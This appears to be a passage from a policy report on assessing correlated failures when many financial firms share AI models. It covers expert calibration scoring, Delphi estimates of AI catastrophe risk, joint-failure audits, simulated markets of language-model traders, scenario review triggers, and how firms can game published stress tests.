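The organiser can weight all experts equally or test them first. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains the best-known test. Experts answer "seed" questions whose answers are known to the organiser but not to them. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the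 time, and above the high value 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in these four ranges.

If s(k) is the share that actually falls in interval k, p(k) is the share that should, and N is the number of questions, the test statistic is

T = 2N × the sum over k of s(k) × ln( s(k) / p(k) ).

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with 2, 8, 9 and 1 answers in the four intervals scores about 0.83. A second expert, whose ranges are too narrow, has 4, 6, 6 and 4 and scores about 0.006. The organiser multiplies the calibration score by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product to set each expert's weight. Even if the overconfident expert scores twice as high for narrowness, the first expert gets almost 99%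 of the weight.

The test assumes that the seed questions are independent, but a common shock can link them. If ten of the questions concern the same cloud outage, an expert who misjudged that outage gets all ten wrong. Calleo found that in three social-science studies, 18–21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11–13 independent ones. If the 20 questions above carry only as much information as 12 independent ones, a simple correction raises the overconfident expert's score about tenfold, from 0.006 to about 0.06, which is still poor.

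It is also unclear how much performance weighting helps. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a comparison in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the comparison favoured performance weights because it used the same questions and formula that had set them. Critics cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) argue that ten seed questions are far too few and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Good seed questions are scarce for AI failures. Someone who can estimate how long cloud outages last may know little about how a new model will fail. Equal weights, published with the full spread of answers, are probably the safer default.

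### What experts have estimated about AI risk

The largest recent exercise used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

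On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They put the chance for dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%, or 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions. They considered finance one of the three most vulnerable sectors.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance would be 85% if they were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) and 10% if they all had the same cause. The researchers warn against adding the risks up, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories are also much broader than the failure of a shared model, so an insurer can't use these percentages in its accumulation calculation.

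The experts specialised in AI risk but had no track record of accurate forecasting, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. They disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, which is the estimate an assessor of rare events most needs.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine security experts estimated how AI that could complete increasingly difficult tasks would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Their answers varied more as the tasks got harder, so they agreed least about the most capable AI. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The estimates are more useful for showing which step of an attack the experts disagree about.

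Such exercises can take up to a month of experts' part-time work for one risk model, so the same team also tried five personas played by a language model. These matched the human experts fairly well on probabilities, but they gave lower estimates for quantities such as damage and were more certain. Answers from a single model tend to share errors, so the five personas shouldn't be treated as five independent experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, adds that human experts disagree so much that the standard for judging simulated experts is itself uncertain.

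Human experts also share blind spots. In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters only 9.7%. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, so general caution doesn't fully explain their errors on AI.

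The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it showed no sign of beating a simple extrapolation of past trends. Averaging removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. The objection to expert judgement is therefore strong for questions about how fast AI will improve. It is weaker where experts get regular feedback, as a bank's engineers do on how long it takes to restore a database. An organiser should ask the engineers about recovery, compare any forecast of AI progress with the trend, and publish the outlying answers as well as the average.

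*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure. A panel that meets just after a widely reported outage might therefore overrate outages and neglect silent errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes asking the same panel repeatedly as a partial remedy. Repetition helps to separate a real change of mind from noise.

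### Counting joint failures directly

Assessors can measure some of what they now ask experts to guess. In a joint-failure audit, many deployers test their systems with the same faulty input or model version in a safe environment, and the assessor counts how many fail. The audit would cover the whole process, including fixed limits and human checks, whereas existing studies have mostly compared models' answers.

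Suppose 40 lenders use one model, and the assessor prepares a version that underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants:

1. The assessor writes 100 loan applications that a sound lender should refuse.
2. Each lender processes them in its usual way with the faulty version. It fails the test if it approves more than 20.
3. The lenders repeat the test with the normal version, to show how many would have failed anyway.
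4. They repeat it with separately trained models, to show how much of the joint failure comes from sharing one.

If 28 of 40 lenders fail with the faulty version and two fail with the normal one, the fault clearly matters. If the 40 are a fair sample, the share that would fail is probably between 55% and 82%. That range is much narrower than the 2–60% range for the share of clients that claim in the insurance example, although a failed test doesn't always mean a claim. The assessor can get this estimate in a week, without waiting for a real fault.

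Blier-Wong proposes a similar comparison for insurers, which has no results yet. Researchers would keep the insured properties, storms, data and later calculations the same, and replace a shared AI model with separately trained ones. They could then see how much more closely the insurers' errors move together when they share a model, and whether the effect shrinks once each insurer adapts the model to its own claims. Finally, they would work out how the shared error affects the money each insurer sets aside.

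An audit shows what happens if a fault occurs, but not how often faults occur. It also covers only faults that somebody thought of. Staff who know about the test may check more carefully than usual. Results can also go out of date without notice. For example, a provider can change how much computing a model uses to reason while keeping the same version name.

### Simulating markets of AI agents

When harm comes from agents reacting to one another, testing each system separately isn't enough. Researchers can build an artificial market, give simulated fund managers money, instructions and news, and let their orders move prices. They then change one thing at a time, such as how many managers use the same model, and measure whether the managers sell together.

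The Bank of England's work with foreign authorities on herding, mentioned earlier, uses such simulations. According to Breeden, it could also explore whether giving AI trading agents different objectives would prevent herding. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which managers that use language models and managers that follow fixed rules make investment decisions under the same conditions. The fixed-rule managers provide a baseline. If both groups sell after bad news, the news may explain the selling, but if only the language-model managers sell together, the models are a likelier cause.

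The researchers also plan to study how stress amplifies this behaviour and to test interventions, according to BIS. They intend to publish a proof-of-concept report. The project covers investment portfolios, so it won't show whether AI agents that manage customers' deposits would all move the money at once.

It is hard to know how far to trust such simulated markets. Lopez-Lira (2025) built one in which language-model traders produced bubbles and the wording of their instructions could make them behave alike. But *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models kept closer to an asset's underlying value than people do and did not reproduce the large bubbles seen in experiments with humans. This makes them poor stand-ins for human investors. It matters less when studying AI investors, though real markets will contain both for some time. For now, a supervisor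 can use simulations to find conditions worth watching, such as many funds giving their agents nearly identical instructions, but not to estimate how far prices would fall.

### When to reopen a scenario

Any scenario for AI goes out of date, so its designers should decide in advance what will make them revise it. For a scenario about attackers who use AI, they might choose these triggers:

- a fixed date, 12 months after the last review
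- a fourfold increase in the length of software task that the best models can complete
- the release of an open-weight model as capable as one the scenario assumes only trusted firms can use
- a rise from 2% to 10% in the share of surveyed firms that give any AI agent broad autonomy
- a change of model or cloud provider at a supplier that many firms share

METR's latest estimate is that task length doubles every 3.6 months, so the second trigger would come after about seven months, well before the annual review. The fixed date is a backstop in case progress slows or the measure stops working.

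A trigger can work only if its data are updated often enough. The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms' use of AI every two years, which is not often enough for the adoption trigger. Large exercises are also slow, and the Bank of England's current operational stress test will take about 15 months from launch to published findings. Task length would grow about 18-fold in that time at METR's rate, so a trigger should be able to change a test that has already begun.

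AI companies already use another kind of trigger, which requires certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues object that nobody measures the risk itself in these schemes, so nobody knows whether the safeguards are enough. That criticism has less force against a trigger that only prompts the assessor to reopen a scenario, since the other methods can help decide what to do.

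### Comparing the methods

| Method | Question | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse stress test | What could cause this outcome? | Who depends on what, and how long switching takes | Misses causes nobody listed |
| Recovery standard | Can we restore the service in time? | Rehearsed recovery times | Little help with silent errors |
| Range of assumptions | Which decision is tolerable in every case? | Costs, and defensible limits for each assumption | The limits are a judgement |
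| Expert judgement | What do informed people expect? | Experts' time and good test questions | Shared blind spots |
| Joint-failure audit | How many deployers fail if this fault occurs? | Access to deployers' systems | Doesn't show how often the fault occurs |
| Simulation | When might agents amplify a shock? | Realistic agents and market rules | Size of the effect is unreliable |
| Review trigger | When is the scenario out of date? | Frequent measures of capability and use | Fast changes can outrun the data |

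The methods work better together. A reverse stress test might identify the fraud model as the main danger, and an audit could then show how many banks would catch a fault in it through their own checks.

### Is severity arbitrary without data?

A bank might reasonably ask why a supervisor chose two days and half of all accounts instead of one day or a quarter. The supervisor can't justify those numbers from records of AI failures, and data alone could never settle the choice, because it is mainly about how much harm a country will accept. Aviation regulators have far better data and still had to choose a standard. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

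How much this matters depends on the decision. Checking whether the login service runs on the same cloud takes little effort and is useful however severe the failure. But making banks hold £5 billion instead of £1 billion against a shared AI failure is costly, and the methods here can't show which figure is right. A supervisor should admit that such a number is a policy choice, and should start with measures that are worthwhile across a wide range of assumptions.

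### What happens when firms know the test?

Publishing a scenario can make firms more alike. If a supervisor announces a test based on the failure of one cloud region, every bank may move its backup to the same neighbouring region. All of them would then do well in the test, but a failure of the second region would hit them together. Publication also has benefits, especially for small firms that can't afford to design their own scenarios, and it lets banks coordinate their plans for the same event. A sensible compromise is to publish the outcome that firms must withstand but withhold the cause, the timing and the names of the suppliers that fail. The supervisor still has to compare the firms' plans, because many banks could choose the same backup even without knowing these details.

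Tests can also reward firms more for passing than for preparing, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's capital test did. The Bank of England's exploratory tests avoid much of this problem because no bank can fail them. The Bank invites the most important firms in rotation, but taking part is voluntary. A badly prepared bank could decline, so good results from the volunteers may be weak evidence about the rest.

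A supervisor could make the tests harder to game without adding a pass mark. Each bank would predict how long it needs to restore a service, then rehearse the recovery on a day it didn't choose. A bank that predicts six hours and takes 30 learns that its plans underestimate the recovery time, and it gains nothing by making an optimistic prediction.
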